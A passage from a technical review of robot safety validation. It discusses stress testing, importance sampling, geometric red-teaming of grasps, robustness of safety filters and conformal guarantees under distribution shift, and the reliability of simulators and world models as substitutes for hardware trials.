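- Oily floor, pallet, reading on time: 0.01 × 0.05 × 0.80 = 0.0004.

The learner should therefore settle on combining the wet floor with a late reading. Testers who tried the changes one at a time would have missed this accident, because neither change causes a collision alone.

Lee used the method on a prototype aircraft collision avoidance system to look for the most likely ways two aircraft could nearly collide. A second version searches for situations where one system fails and another doesn't, so engineers can use it to check whether retraining has introduced new failures. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) extended the method to self-driving cars and found that deep reinforcement learning discovered more probable failures than an earlier tree search, and more efficiently.

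The reward can also mislead the learner. Koren and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Adaptive Stress Testing without Domain Heuristics using Go-Explore*, point out that a learner rewarded for choosing likely events may choose only those and never find a failure. Engineers usually prevent this with a hint, such as a smaller penalty when the car gets closer to the pedestrian. Koren and Kochenderfer used Go-Explore, an algorithm for problems with very rare rewards, and found failures without any hint in scenarios where other reinforcement learning methods found none. A search that finds no failure is therefore weak evidence of safety, because a better search may still find one.

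### Drawing dangerous cases more often

The most likely accident accounts for only part of the total risk. In the last example, the robot can also hit the pallet when the floor is oily and a reading is late. This has a probability of 0.0001 and brings the total collision rate to 0.0014 per run. Testers would need about 71,000 runs of ordinary simulation to estimate this rate to within about 10%, and nearly all of those runs would end without a collision.

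*Importance sampling* reduces that number. The testers draw dangerous conditions more often than they really occur, then give each collision a weight to correct for this:

weight = real probability of the conditions / probability of drawing them in the test.

Suppose they draw the three kinds of floor equally often, and include a pallet in half the runs and a late reading in half. Each combination then comes up in one run out of twelve. In 1,200 runs, each of the three dangerous combinations occurs about 100 times and causes a collision every time.

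| Conditions with a pallet | Real probability | Weight | Expected collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wet floor, late reading | 0.0009 | 0.0108 | 100 |
| Oily floor, reading on time | 0.0004 | 0.0048 | 100 |
| Oily floor, late reading | 0.0001 | 0.0012 | 100 |

The weights add up to 1.68, and 1.68 / 1,200 = 0.0014, the correct rate. About 500 runs give the precision that previously required 71,000.

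The reduction in test runs depends on knowing roughly which conditions are dangerous. Suppose the robot also has a software fault that occasionally makes it crash on a dry floor with no pallet and a reading that arrives on time. Runs in those conditions have a weight of about 8.2, so a single such crash in 1,200 runs would add 0.0068 to the estimate, nearly five times the contribution of all other crashes combined. More often, the testers would see no such crash and report a rate that was too low.

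Importance sampling has been most useful for self-driving cars, because ordinary testing takes so long. Feng, Sun and colleagues report in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (*Nature*, 2023) that human drivers in the United States crash about 1.9 times per million miles. They estimate that a car would have to drive hundreds of millions of miles or more to show that it matches this rate. Virginia Tech's *Researchers work to create the ultimate driver’s test for automated vehicles* (2026) still gives a similar figure.

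Feng and colleagues surrounded the car under test with simulated drivers who behave normally except at selected moments, when one of them may make a dangerous manoeuvre. A neural network learns when and how often this should happen. Ordinary reinforcement learning made no progress on a simpler version of this problem, in which the network only had to cause crashes, because almost all the data came from uneventful driving. The team therefore discarded the 99.3% of time steps that had no real chance of a crash and trained only on the rest.

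In a test on a two-lane highway, the car crashed in about 1 in 6 million normal runs of 400 m and 1 in 310 runs with the trained drivers. After weighting, the two crash rates agreed. To reach a set precision, ordinary simulation needed 190 million runs and the new method needed 91,000, about 2,100 times fewer. The reduction in runs was smaller than the 20,000-fold increase in crash frequency because the crashes had very unequal weights. In one variant, the network collected its training data with the same driving policy it was improving, and the resulting test underestimated the crash rate. Feng and colleagues also tested a real car on closed tracks with simulated traffic around it.

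University of Michigan Engineering's *Self-driving cars: Near-miss driving data can expedite AV algorithm training* (2026) reports that training on simulation data with near misses as well as crashes improved a vehicle's safety performance by 90% in tests on the university's track. A vehicle can learn from near misses how to avoid crashes that it would otherwise seldom encounter.

For an indoor robot, the main obstacle is estimating the real probability used in the weight. Feng and colleagues could estimate it from large records of ordinary driving, but few warehouses have recorded how often a pallet stands just behind a corner. If the testers assume 5% and the truth is 15%, their estimate of the collision rate will be a third of the true rate, however many runs they make.

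### Small changes of shape that break a grasp

A search for failures can be useful even without probabilities. In *Geometric Red-Teaming for Robotic Manipulation*, Goel, Wang and colleagues (2025) looked for small changes to an object's shape that make a trained robot fail. They took the idea from computer security, where a "red team" attacks a system to find its weaknesses before a real attacker does.

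Their program pulls on a few points of a digital model of the object, holds other points still and lets the surface between them bend smoothly. A person or a vision-language model chooses the points. The program tests the robot on many of these shapes in simulation, keeps the ones it fails on most often, changes them a little more and repeats. It needs only the robot's success rate on each shape, so it works with any policy.

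For a widely used grasping network, the worst shapes reduced the success rate by an average of 76% across 22 household objects. When the researchers limited how far the shapes' points could move, the reduction was still 58%. The worst shapes found by random changes reduced success by 63% to 65%, nearly as much as those found by the guided search, which suggests that the network's weaknesses were common and easy to find.

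Goel and colleagues then 3D-printed some of the worst shapes and tested them on real arms. They ran 40 trials for each plug and 20 for each of the other changed objects.

| Object | Success, original shape | Success, changed shape |
|---|---|---|
| Plug, first change | 90% | 22.5% |
| Plug, second change | 90% | 55% |
| Mustard bottle | 80% | 30% |
| Screwdriver | 90% | 35% |

These drops are far too large to be chance, so the failures are not just simulator errors. The researchers also retrained the plug policy in simulation, separately for each changed plug. On the real arm, success rose from 22.5% to 90% on the first changed plug and from 55% to 82.5% on the second, with little or no loss on the original. However, they tested each retrained policy only on the original plug and the changed plug it was trained on. The results show that engineers can repair a known weakness, but not that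 the robot will handle a different unusual plug any better.

The search also doesn't identify why a shape causes failure, so someone still has to work that out by hand. Goel and colleagues add that shapes found in simulation may not cause failures on real robots in every task, because the simulator only approximates contact and friction.

### Choosing the radius

The most common objection to worst-case bounds is that nobody knows the right radius ρ. Majumdar and colleagues knew the divergence exactly because they had generated both sets of cylinders themselves, and Herceg and Antunes chose a shift that lay inside their radius. These tests confirm the mathematics, but they don't show that an engineer could have picked the radius in advance without knowing, for example, what a building's floors will be like next winter.

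If the testers choose a large radius to be safe, they may fail every robot. With total variation and ρ = 0.5, half the floors can change from dry to oily, which gives the braking robot a worst-case failure rate of 32%. If floors of any kind are allowed, half of them could be lift shafts, so every robot's worst-case failure rate is over 50%.

One way to choose ρ is to measure how much conditions have changed in the past. If no week's mix of floors differed from the yearly average by more than 0.06 in total variation, setting ρ = 0.06 gives a worst case of 5.9%. Conditions next year could still be worse than in any week on record. Comparing different buildings would help, especially if the robot is going to a new one.

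Testers often don't need an exact value for ρ, because they can calculate how large a change the robot can tolerate. If the owner accepts a failure rate of up to 5%, the braking robot meets that limit as long as no more than 4.4% of the floors turn from dry to oily. A building manager may have no opinion about ρ but can probably judge whether more floors than that are likely to become oily.

The same approach can settle a choice between two robots. Suppose a slower robot fails in 3% of its stops on every floor. The faster robot has a lower average failure rate, 2.4%, but its worst-case rate exceeds 3% once about 1% of the floors can turn from dry to oily. The manager only needs to decide whether a shift of more than 1% is plausible, and in a building with forklifts it probably is.

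Testers can also restrict which conditions may change. A total variation radius that allows lift shafts is useless for a building that has none, but one limited to dry, wet and oily floors gives a meaningful bound. The restriction makes the bound tighter but leaves out any unlisted condition. Wasserstein distance is a compromise, since it allows unlisted conditions but lets more probability shift to those that resemble familiar ones.

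### Failures that may never happen

Critics of failure search similarly object that a program free to change anything will find accidents too strange to matter. Engineers could then spend months making a robot handle absurd objects while it still slips on wet floors. The main methods are all designed to prevent this. Adaptive stress testing rewards probable events, *Evaluation as Evolution* penalises unusual traffic, DRAGEN stays close to real objects, and Goel and colleagues can limit how far a shape may bend. Engineers can also build a case that the search finds and test it, as Goel and colleagues did with their printed plugs.

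These safeguards depend on an accurate model of what is normal, and such models are least reliable for rare events. In the braking example, the most likely accident was a wet floor with a late reading. If readings are actually late in 2% of runs instead of 20%, that accident has a probability of 0.00009, and an oily floor with an on-time reading is more than five times as likely as that accident. Engineers who trusted the 20% figure would fix the sensor delay before addressing the oily floor, which is the more common danger.

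Engineers need accurate probabilities to report a failure rate, but they may only need to know that the failure can happen to decide on a repair. If they can remove the 0.1 s delay in an afternoon, they should do it whether readings are late in 20% of runs or in 2%.

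## Do safety methods keep working when conditions change?

Every safety method depends on an assumption about the robot's surroundings. The braking robot's filter is safe only if full brakes slow the robot by at least 1.5 m/s², SafeOpt needs a correct value of L, and KnowNo needs new situations to come from the same source as its examples. Researchers disagree about how much a method still protects the robot when nobody knows whether its assumption is true.

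Defenders of guarantees argue that engineers can check a stated assumption and widen it. A technician can measure the braking on every floor of a new building, and if one floor allows only 1.2 m/s², the engineers can enter that value and the guarantee holds again. If the defenders are right, a method should stay within its promised failure rate wherever its assumption is true, and its other failures should have causes that someone could have measured. Critics argue that assumptions fail where safety matters most, because the conditions that make a robot dangerous also make its model and sensors wrong. They would expect failures to rise steeply as conditions become less familiar, and the robot's warning signals to fail at the same time.

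### Filters in unfamiliar obstacle courses

In *SAFTER*, Cinun and Hu (2026) tested both predictions on a simulated Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot that uses a laser scanner to steer between obstacles. A filter with an ordinary control barrier function may check only the current safety margin and let the robot reach a position where it can no longer stop in time. For each command, their filter, SAFTER, also predicts where the robot would be at 20 moments over the next four seconds if it began to stop, and checks each position against 120 laser readings. The filter runs during training too, so the policy learns to work with it.

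The robot trained on five maps with rows of round obstacles and was tested on three new ones. The low-shift map has more obstacles and swaps the start and the goal. The medium-shift map has narrower passages, and the high-shift map has new obstacle sizes, a square obstacle and even tighter gaps. Each method was run 500 times per map. In the table, the first figure in each pair is the success rate and the second is the rate of collisions, falls and contacts with the outer wall. The remaining runs timed out.

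| Method | Low shift | Medium shift | High shift | Travel time, medium shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter (SAC) | 34% / 66% | 21% / 79% | 17% / 83% | 26.3 s |
| SEA-Nav | 94% / 6% | 51% / 49% | 0% / 100% | 14.2 s |
| CBF-RL | 61% / 25% | 46% / 37% | 31% / 54% | 34.9 s |
| CBF-QP | 59% / 41% | 43% / 57% | 18% / 82% | 23.8 s |
| CBF-CF | 69% / 31% | 48% / 52% | 34% / 66% | 24.8 s |
| bCBF-LSE-QP | 99% / 1% | 75% / 25% | 67% / 33% | 29.5 s |
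| SAFTER | 99% / 1% | 89% / 11% | 61% / 39% | 28.1 s |

CBF-QP and CBF-CF check only the current margin. bCBF-LSE-QP makes the same stopping check as SAFTER but takes longer to compute each action. SEA-Nav and CBF-RL are earlier methods for legged robots.

The two methods with a stopping check had the fewest failures on every map, so a better safety condition helped even on maps the robot had never seen. SAFTER's successful runs were moderately slower, taking 13% to 14% longer than CBF-CF's.

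But SAFTER's failure rate also rose as steeply as critics would expect, from 0.3% of runs on its training maps to 39% on the high-shift map. This happened despite a proof that the robot never leaves its safe set. The proof assumes that the model of the robot's motion is right, that the filter acts continuously, and that some command always meets the safety condition. It assumes nothing about the policy, so the filter should protect a bad policy as well as a good one. However, when Cinun and Hu kept the same filter and trained another policy with a cruder estimate of how the filter changes its actions, 94% of runs on the high-shift map failed. The proof's assumptions must therefore have failed often. One possible reason is that the filter requires about a metre of space around the robot's centre at the end of each predicted stop, which a tight gap may not have.

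SEA-Nav failed every run on the high-shift map. On the low-shift map, it succeeded in 94% of runs and took 14 seconds, compared with 31 for SAFTER, so a tester who had only that map might well have chosen SEA-Nav.

On a real Go2 robot, SAFTER succeeded in 73% of trials in one layout and 77% in another, with 30 trials in each. The best of the other methods succeeded in 63% of trials in the first layout, only three fewer successes than SAFTER, but in 17% in the second. All the obstacles stood still, so the trials didn't test how the filter would respond to a person walking across the robot's path.

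### Constrained policies with altered physics

In *CORE-RL*, GS, Ravi and colleagues (2026) tested policies as a buyer might, without access to their code or training records. They compared PPO and TRPO, which ignore cost, with their Lagrangian versions, trained with an average budget of 25 units of cost per episode. In the tests, an episode counted as a failure if the robot didn't complete its task or accumulated more than 100 units of cost. A policy passed if the Clopper-Pearson upper bound on its failure rate was at most 5%.

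The researchers set a simulated car's mass and friction each to 75%, 100% or 125% of normal and ran 10,000 episodes in each of the nine combinations. The table gives the lowest and highest rates across the nine.

| Policy | Exceeded the cost limit | Did not complete the task | Failed in either way | Combinations passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 18.2–21.6% | under 0.1% | 18.2–21.6% | 0 of 9 |
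| PPO-Lagrangian | 3.7–4.4% | 6.7–14.7% | 10.8–18.1% | 0 of 9 |
| TRPO | 17.4–21.9% | 0% | 17.4–21.9% | 0 of 9 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 2.7–3.5% | 1.4–2.0% | 4.6–5.3% | 0 of 9 |

No policy passed, but the altered physics was not the main reason. TRPO-Lagrangian's upper bounds ran from 5.1% to 5.8%, and it narrowly missed the limit even when nothing had changed. Two batches with normal physics gave failure rates of 4.6% and 4.8%, so most of the differences between combinations could be chance. Constrained training reduced violations by a factor of roughly five to seven in every combination. This supports the defenders, as does Wendl and colleagues' finding that SOOPER stayed within its safety budget when the physics differed from what its starting policy was trained on.

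The wet floor in the braking example is also a 25% change, but it turns a safe stop into a collision because the robot is already braking at its limit. The simulated car probably operates further from its limits.

Other changes had far worse effects. After a mild rearrangement of the course, PPO exceeded the cost limit in 91% of episodes instead of 20%. PPO-Lagrangian's constrained training kept the car safe here, with only 1.5% of episodes over the limit, but the car failed to complete its task in 62%. A rearrangement that the researchers labelled "hard" caused fewer failures than the mild one for all four policies, so even test designers can misjudge how severe a change is.

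Sensor noise removed the benefit of adding a constraint to PPO. With noise scaled to 5% of each sensor's range, PPO-Lagrangian's violation rate rose from 3.7% to 18.5%, while PPO's fell from 19.5% to 14.6%. A policy has to locate a hazard to avoid it. TRPO-Lagrangian kept some advantage over TRPO, with violations in 14% of episodes compared with 21%. GS and colleagues trained only one policy with each algorithm, so another training run might give a different ranking.

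A lower violation rate can also be misleading. In another task, a simulated four-legged robot had to obey a cost limit linked to its speed. PPO exceeded the limit in 97.5% of episodes without noise and in none with the same sensor noise. But the noise also raised its task failure rate from 16% to 86%, so the robot was probably no longer moving fast enough to exceed the limit.

### Why conformal guarantees lapse

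Conformal prediction assumes that past errors are representative of future ones, though it assumes nothing about the robot's physics. Suppose the braking robot predicts each stopping distance and adds a margin meant to be large enough in 90% of stops. The engineers record 100 errors, 95 on dry floors and five on wet ones. Every dry error is under 10 cm, and every wet error is between 20 and 40 cm. The margin is the 91st smallest error, which comes from a dry floor. It is too small for every wet floor, but wet floors are rare enough that the 90% rate still holds overall.

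The guarantee requires a new error to be equally likely to land anywhere in the ranking. If the robot moves to a building where half the floors are wet, half of the new errors land near the top, and the margin is large enough in just under half of all stops. The drop in how often the margin is large enough can't exceed the total variation distance between the error distributions in the two buildings, which is 45 percentage points here. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (2026) describes a more general bound for shifts that nobody can specify exactly.

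*Weighted* conformal prediction can restore the guarantee by giving each recorded error a weight,

w(x) = probability of condition x in use / probability of condition x in the recorded data.

Each dry error gets a weight of 0.50/0.95, or about 0.53, and each wet error gets 0.50/0.05 = 10. The robot then chooses a margin that covers 90% of the total weight. That margin has to equal one of the wet errors, so the result now depends heavily on five wet stops. By a standard measure of effective sample size, the 100 weighted stops are equivalent to about 19 unweighted ones.

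The weights must be correct, and each kind of floor must still produce the same errors as before. If the engineers have no recorded stops on oil, they have nothing to weight. If a floor wears smooth but looks the same, the weights don't change. The ratio is also hard to calculate when x is a camera image, and *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) says this difficulty has held back practical use.

Engineers usually have to estimate the weights. *Weighted Bayesian Conformal Prediction* (Lou and Luo, 2026) proves limits on the real failure rate that depend on the error in those estimates, and in its tests the rate stayed close to its target. Results are less encouraging when the relationship between conditions and outcomes changes too. *Conformal Prediction under Exponential-Tilt Joint Shift* (Choi, 2026) tests a correction that also adjusts the model's predictions, without labelled outcomes from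 the new setting. When the assumed form of the shift was right and the shift could be identified from the new inputs, the prediction ranges were about 30% shorter than with weights alone and still reliable. In other synthetic tests the adjustment made them much less reliable, and on real data it gave no consistent benefit.

Another approach lets a model label the new data itself. In *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift*, Siahkali, Verma and Gupta (2026) found that this recovers some of the lost reliability but produces larger sets of possible answers. A robot using KnowNo would then ask for help more often.

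If conditions drift slowly, engineers can give recent errors more weight, as *Conformal Prediction for Distribution-to-Distribution Regression* (2026) explains. *Adaptive* methods change the margin after each result and work without a description of the shift. For example, the braking robot could add 9 cm to its margin whenever the margin is too small and subtract 1 cm whenever it is large enough. As long as the errors have some upper limit, the margin will be too small in about 10% of stops in the long run, however the floors change.

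An adaptive method increases its safety margin only after an error. If the margin is 8 cm and the errors jump to 30 cm, the robot overshoots three times before the margin is large enough. Those overshoots are acceptable on open floor but not in front of a person.

*Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that robots behave differently when their margins change, so errors measured with the old margins may no longer apply. Its method allows for this change.

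### A failure detector among new objects

*SAFECAST* (Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues, 2026) studied how far extra data can repair a calibration that no longer holds. It builds on SAFE, a detector that uses the internal activations of a vision-language-action model to estimate the risk of failure at each moment of a run. SAFE raises an alarm when the estimated risk passes a conformal threshold set from earlier successful runs.

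SAFECAST adds *contrast examples*, which are new runs of familiar tasks with extra objects in view or a reworded instruction. The researchers used these runs both to train the detector and to set its threshold. They then tested it on a real robot arm with new objects, new tasks, clutter, different lighting and altered starting positions. They scored each detector by

F1 = 2 × failures caught / (2 × failures caught + failures missed + false alarms),

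averaged over a range of alarm thresholds. A perfect detector scores 1.

| Detector | F1 with π0 | F1 with π0-FAST |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE | 0.41 | 0.75 |
| Contrast examples for the threshold only | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| Contrast examples for training only | 0.58 | 0.81 |
| Contrast examples for both (SAFECAST) | 0.54 | 0.81 |
| Alarm in every run | 0.73 | 0.77 |

Contrast examples clearly helped, and by this measure most of the gain came from training on them rather than from recalibrating. But with π0, every detector scored worse than an alarm that always sounds. A constant alarm would be useless in practice, and it scores well here because about 58% of the runs failed, but the detectors still did poorly under these conditions. At a setting meant to limit false alarms to about 10% with π0, SAFE scored only 0.17 and SAFECAST 0.30.

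In simulation, Rajaprakash and colleagues added runs with different lighting, tabletop textures and sentence structures, but detectors that used this larger collection generally did worse than the one that used only extra objects and simple rewording. They acknowledge that SAFECAST does not restore the conformal guarantee and may still miss failures under changes unlike its contrast examples. Widening an assumption is therefore much harder for a learned detector than for the braking filter, where an engineer only has to change one number.

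### Networks that are wrong together

Many robots judge whether a situation is unfamiliar by comparing several neural networks. UNISafe does this, and so does the practical version of SOOPER. The weakness of this method is easiest to see if we write the error of network i as

errorᵢ = b + eᵢ,

where all the networks share b and eᵢ is specific to one of them. Disagreement reveals only the eᵢ. Suppose five networks have learned from stops at up to 1 m/s, and all of them extend the trend as a nearly straight line. For a stop from 2 m/s they predict between 61 and 65 cm, but the true distance is 1 m. They differ by 4 cm and are wrong by at least 35 cm. Adding more networks of the same kind wouldn't help.

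Networks often share errors because they have the same design and learn from the same data. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026), on networks that replace engineering simulations, warns that closely correlated networks report little uncertainty even when their common prediction is wrong. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) found in practice that when the inputs shifted, errors grew but the networks still agreed, and combining them improved a standard score of their predictions by less than 3%. *Position* (2025) shows on a synthetic problem that networks can also report a shared bias as randomness in the data. A robot relying on such a report would wrongly conclude that more data couldn't help.

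Disagreement can also be too high. Young proves that when the data don't determine the answer, how much the networks disagree depends on how the engineers initialised them. In his simplified model, doubling the scale of the random starting values quadruples the reported uncertainty, even though the robot's data are the same.

Disagreement among networks is still a useful warning, as UNISafe's tests showed, but agreement is weak evidence that a situation is safe. A robot needs a second check that doesn't share the networks' errors, such as Cao and Bansal's comparison of each prediction with the next camera image.

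### An experiment that could settle the dispute

The evidence so far supports the defenders on modest changes in physics and the critics on new layouts, noisy sensors and learned detectors. Little of it covers safety during learning, because SAFTER, CORE-RL and SAFECAST all tested policies that had finished learning. Cinun and Hu also chose the test maps for their own filter. SOOPER did learn on a real car and stayed within budget in all five training runs, but its designers chose the conditions, and five successes out of five are compatible with a method that goes over budget in up to 45% of runs.

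In a better experiment, the designers of each method would give their code and a written list of assumptions to an outside team, which would then choose the floors, loads and lighting. The team would let the robot learn in each setting, with foam pallets in place of real ones, and record every collision, near miss and human intervention from the first action onwards. They would also record how much work the robot completed, because a robot can have few accidents simply by hardly moving. Afterwards, they would measure each floor to check whether the stated assumptions had been true.

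Defenders would expect nearly all the collisions to happen on floors that broke a stated assumption, and that a technician with a friction meter could identify those floors in advance. Critics would expect many collisions on floors that had passed every check, with the robot's uncertainty estimate still low just before impact. The team would need 59 complete training runs without a collision to show with 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of training runs include one. That is a lot of work for one laboratory, but several with the same robot could share it, as the RoboArena evaluators did.

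## Can simulated tests stand in for tests on real robots?

An outside team can test the braking robot on foam pallets, but it can't ask people to step in front of the robot on a wet floor. Supporters of simulation argue that such tests can only be run in software. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Gemini Robotics Team, Google DeepMind, 2025) gives the example of checking that a robot won't put plastic on a stove or leave broken glass on the floor, where staging the real scene could hurt someone.

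Critics reply that a simulator is most likely to be wrong in these cases. Friction and contact are hard to model, and accidents are rare in the data that simulators learn from. If the simulated floor has more grip than the real wet floor, the simulation will show the robot stopping short of a person the real robot would hit.

If the supporters are right, simulated failure rates should be close enough to real ones for deciding whether a robot may be used, and dangers found in simulation should also appear on hardware. If the critics are right, robots should often pass tests in simulation that they fail on hardware.

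### Ranking policies and predicting their failure rates

Researchers usually check a simulator by running several policies both in simulation and on hardware, then comparing the success rates. *Pearson correlation* measures how close the pairs of rates lie to a straight line. It is 1 if they lie exactly on a rising line and 0 if there is no linear relationship. *Mean maximum rank violation* (MMRV) measures how badly the simulator misorders the policies. For n policies with real success rates R₁, …, Rₙ,

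MMRV = (1/n) × Σᵢ maxⱼ V(i, j),

where V(i, j) is |Rᵢ − Rⱼ| if simulation and reality put policies i and j in different orders, and 0 otherwise. Confusing two nearly equal policies therefore costs little.

Suppose engineers test three braking policies on hardware and in three simulators. The table gives the share of stops in which the robot avoids the pallet.

| | Hardware | Simulator 1 | Simulator 2 | Simulator 3 |
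|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 95% | 70% | 40% | 99.5% |
| Policy B | 90% | 75% | 75% | 99% |
| Policy C | 60% | 40% | 70% | 96% |
| Correlation with hardware | | 0.97 | −0.50 | 1.00 |
| MMRV | | 0.03 | 0.25 | 0 |

Simulator 1 ranks policies A and B in the wrong order, but their real rates differ by only 5 points, so its MMRV is (0.05 + 0.05 + 0)/3 = 0.03. Simulator 2 ranks the best policy last, so its MMRV is (0.35 + 0.05 + 0.35)/3 = 0.25.

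Simulator 3 scores perfectly on both measures, but the failure rates it predicts are all one-tenth of the real ones. An owner who relied on it and accepted failures in up to 5% of stops would approve all three policies, including policy C, which hits the pallet in 40% of real stops.

### Predicting failures from edited photographs

The cheapest substitute for a hardware test simulates no motion at all. Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Red Teaming*, used edited photographs to predict how well a robot arm would grasp objects under changed conditions. Their method has four steps:

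1. An image generator edits photographs from the start of ordinary runs, for example by turning the light blue or adding a person near the table. A vision-language model discards edits that don't match the request.
2. The policy processes each edited image, and a program measures how far the policy's internal representation of it lies from those of the most similar training images.
3. The program flags the image as unfamiliar if this distance exceeds a threshold. The policy fails in about 35% of ordinary runs, so conformal prediction sets the threshold to flag about 35% of ordinary images.
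4. The share of edited images that the program flags is the predicted failure rate under that change.

More than 500 hardware trials tested the predictions for two policies and twelve changes. On average, the predicted success rate was off by 10 percentage points for one policy and 19 for the other. With about 20 trials per condition, each success rate measured on hardware has a standard error of up to 11 points, so the test could hardly have detected predictions more accurate than those for the first policy.

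Changing the table's height by a few centimetres cut one policy's success rate from about 65% to about 10%, while a person standing near the table made little difference. The method correctly predicted that the height would matter much more than the person. Majumdar and colleagues then collected about an hour of demonstrations in each of the three conditions where it predicted the worst performance. After retraining, success rates in those conditions were two to seven times as high as before.

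The method is a good way to decide what to test or practise next. But the paper acknowledges that it can't detect a change the camera can't see, such as a heavier object that looks the same. It would also make the same prediction for a dry floor and a wet floor that looks dry. And it predicts only whether the arm will fail to grasp, not whether it will hit a person beside the table.

### Running the policy inside generated video

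A world model can generate the images that follow the first one. The Gemini Robotics Team fine-tuned Veo 2, a video generator, on robot recordings. The fine-tuned model uses the current camera images and the robot's next intended positions to generate what the robot's four cameras would see next. The policy responds to those images with new actions, and the cycle continues for 8 seconds. A person then watches the video and decides whether the robot succeeded.

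The team compared eight versions of a VLA on five tasks for a two-armed robot and checked the simulated results against more than 1,600 real trials. Under ordinary conditions, the simulated runs ranked the versions accurately. For a harder test, the team used an image editor to change the background, add a small or large soft toy, or give the robot an unfamiliar object to handle, then recreated these scenes on real tables. For the best version, the predicted and real success rates across the kinds of change had a correlation of 0.86 and an MMRV of 0.06. An unfamiliar object reduced success the most both in simulation and on hardware, followed by a new background.

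These results are encouraging, but they cover only four kinds of change. The predicted success rates were also too low, so an owner who relied on them would be too cautious. This error also means that nobody can read a real failure rate directly from the video.

The team also searched for dangerous behaviour. A language model selected scenes with a hazard and an ambiguous request, so that the robot had to combine the image with the instruction to act safely. The robot in the video touched a person's hand when told to grab a red block quickly, and it closed a laptop without first removing a pair of scissors. The team rebuilt the scenes with props, and the real robot behaved in the same unsafe ways.

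I think this is the best evidence for the supporters, because the search revealed real dangers without putting anyone at risk. But the study doesn't measure what share of predicted dangers failed to appear on hardware, or what share of real dangers the video missed. Like adaptive stress testing, this kind of search can reveal dangers but can't show that a robot is safe.

The videos are also only eight seconds long, which is enough for a hard stop but not for clearing a table. Contact with small objects is still difficult to simulate, and in one video a new object appeared while the gripper was touching something else. People have to score the runs, which limits how many the team can use.

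### One policy in two simulators

A policy can do very well in one simulator and fail completely in another. Kim (2026), in *ROBOGATE*, fine-tuned NVIDIA's GR00T N1.6, a VLA, on LIBERO data. The same trained network succeeded in 97.65% of runs in LIBERO, which uses the MuJoCo physics engine, but in none of 68 pick-and-place scenarios in NVIDIA's Isaac Sim. Every failure was a missed grasp. A scripted controller succeeded in all 68 scenarios, so the tasks were possible.

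Kim concludes that a high benchmark score doesn't show that a policy is ready for industrial work. The result supports that conclusion, but it doesn't show that the choice of simulator caused the whole drop. Kim describes the conditions as otherwise identical in one passage but lists differences in object shapes, table layout and camera placement in another. In LIBERO-Plus, moving the camera alone made π0 fail most of its runs. Kim's study also included no hardware trials, so nobody knows which simulator was closer to reality.

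Another result from the same work is more relevant to the braking robot. In 20,000 simulated runs of a scripted arm, friction predicted success better than any other factor. The arm succeeded in fewer than 10% of runs at the lowest friction and more than 70% at high friction. A simulator with the wrong friction can therefore give a badly wrong failure rate, even if its images are perfect.

Yang, Dagli and colleagues (2026) had better results with Isaac Sim in *RoboLab*. They built 120 realistic tabletop tasks and tested policies trained only on real-world data. The best policy, π0.5, succeeded in 28% of runs. Four of the policies also had scores from RoboArena's hardware comparisons, and the simulator ranked them in the same order, although the correlation between the scores was only 0.68. A random ranking of four policies would match about 4% of the time. RoboArena scores come from pairwise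 comparisons, so they can't be used to check the simulated failure rates. Few of the tasks depend on precise force or complicated friction.

A test that ranks four policies correctly may misrank another four. In *Critical Interval MSE*, Huang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) studied a test that compares a policy's proposed actions with an expert's, without executing them. The average difference ranked policies perfectly when they varied in training time, but almost in reverse when they varied in the amount of training data. Counting only the critical moments, such as the grasp, corrected most of the error, but agreement with actual performance was weaker on skills that the policies hadn't trained on.

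### Failures that look like successes

Newer world models' predictions can, on average, match results on real robots very closely. In *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026), a world model predicted the results of 540 runs by six RoboArena policies, with a correlation of 0.983 and an MMRV of 0.002. The model received the first image and the policy's actions, and GPT-5 judged the resulting videos. Because the policies didn't react to the generated images, this tests whether the model can predict the outcome of given actions, not what a policy would do in a scene that nobody has set up.

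A model can also predict success rates well on average but be wrong about individual runs. *Skeleton-Grounded Latent Action Model for Robot World Models* (2026) reports an average error of only 4.8 percentage points in the predicted success rates of seven policies. But its other figures imply that nine of the 105 real runs succeeded, and that the model predicted ten successes but was right about only three. The seven false successes nearly cancelled out the six real ones it missed.

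Unlike the Veo simulator, many world models overestimate how well robots will perform. Both models tested in *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) made tasks look easier than they were on the real robot. *PlayWorld* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.88 over 18 policies, but also shows how a success invented by the model can distort a prediction. In *DreamTrue* (2026), earlier models showed the robot completing tasks after it had failed to grasp the object. DreamTrue's own model reduced the average error in success rates from 12.9 to 7.1 points, measured against another simulator rather than a real robot.

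Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *World Models Dream of Success*. A model that has seen only one action in each situation can learn to predict the outcome without learning what a different action would do. They took successful action sequences, weakened the grip or released the object early, and ran them to see which actually failed. After ordinary fine-tuning, a world model still rated 80% of 484 such failures as likely successes.

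Further training on the spoiled sequences, including those that still succeeded, reduced this figure to between 30% and 43% in four repetitions. On a real arm that moved a cup, a model trained only on successful runs rated 27 of 30 failures as successes. That fell to 10 for one repaired model and 12 for another. However, in simulation the repair also raised the share of successful runs that the model rated as failures, from 31% to 38%.

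These errors are stronger evidence for the critics than a poor ranking would be, because they make robots look safer than they are. Engineers can clearly reduce them, but a model that still labels a third of failures as successes shouldn't be the only basis for judging whether a robot is safe.

Video models refine each prediction in several steps. Using fewer steps saves time but can change which robot policy appears better. In *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026), some models reversed the real ranking of two policies when they used only two steps.

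### Correcting many simulated runs with a few real ones

A biased simulator can still be useful if engineers measure its bias. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, run n trials both on hardware and in simulation, then add many trials in simulation only. In the simpler version of their method,

estimated real success = average of the extra simulated results + average of (real result − simulated result) over the n pairs.

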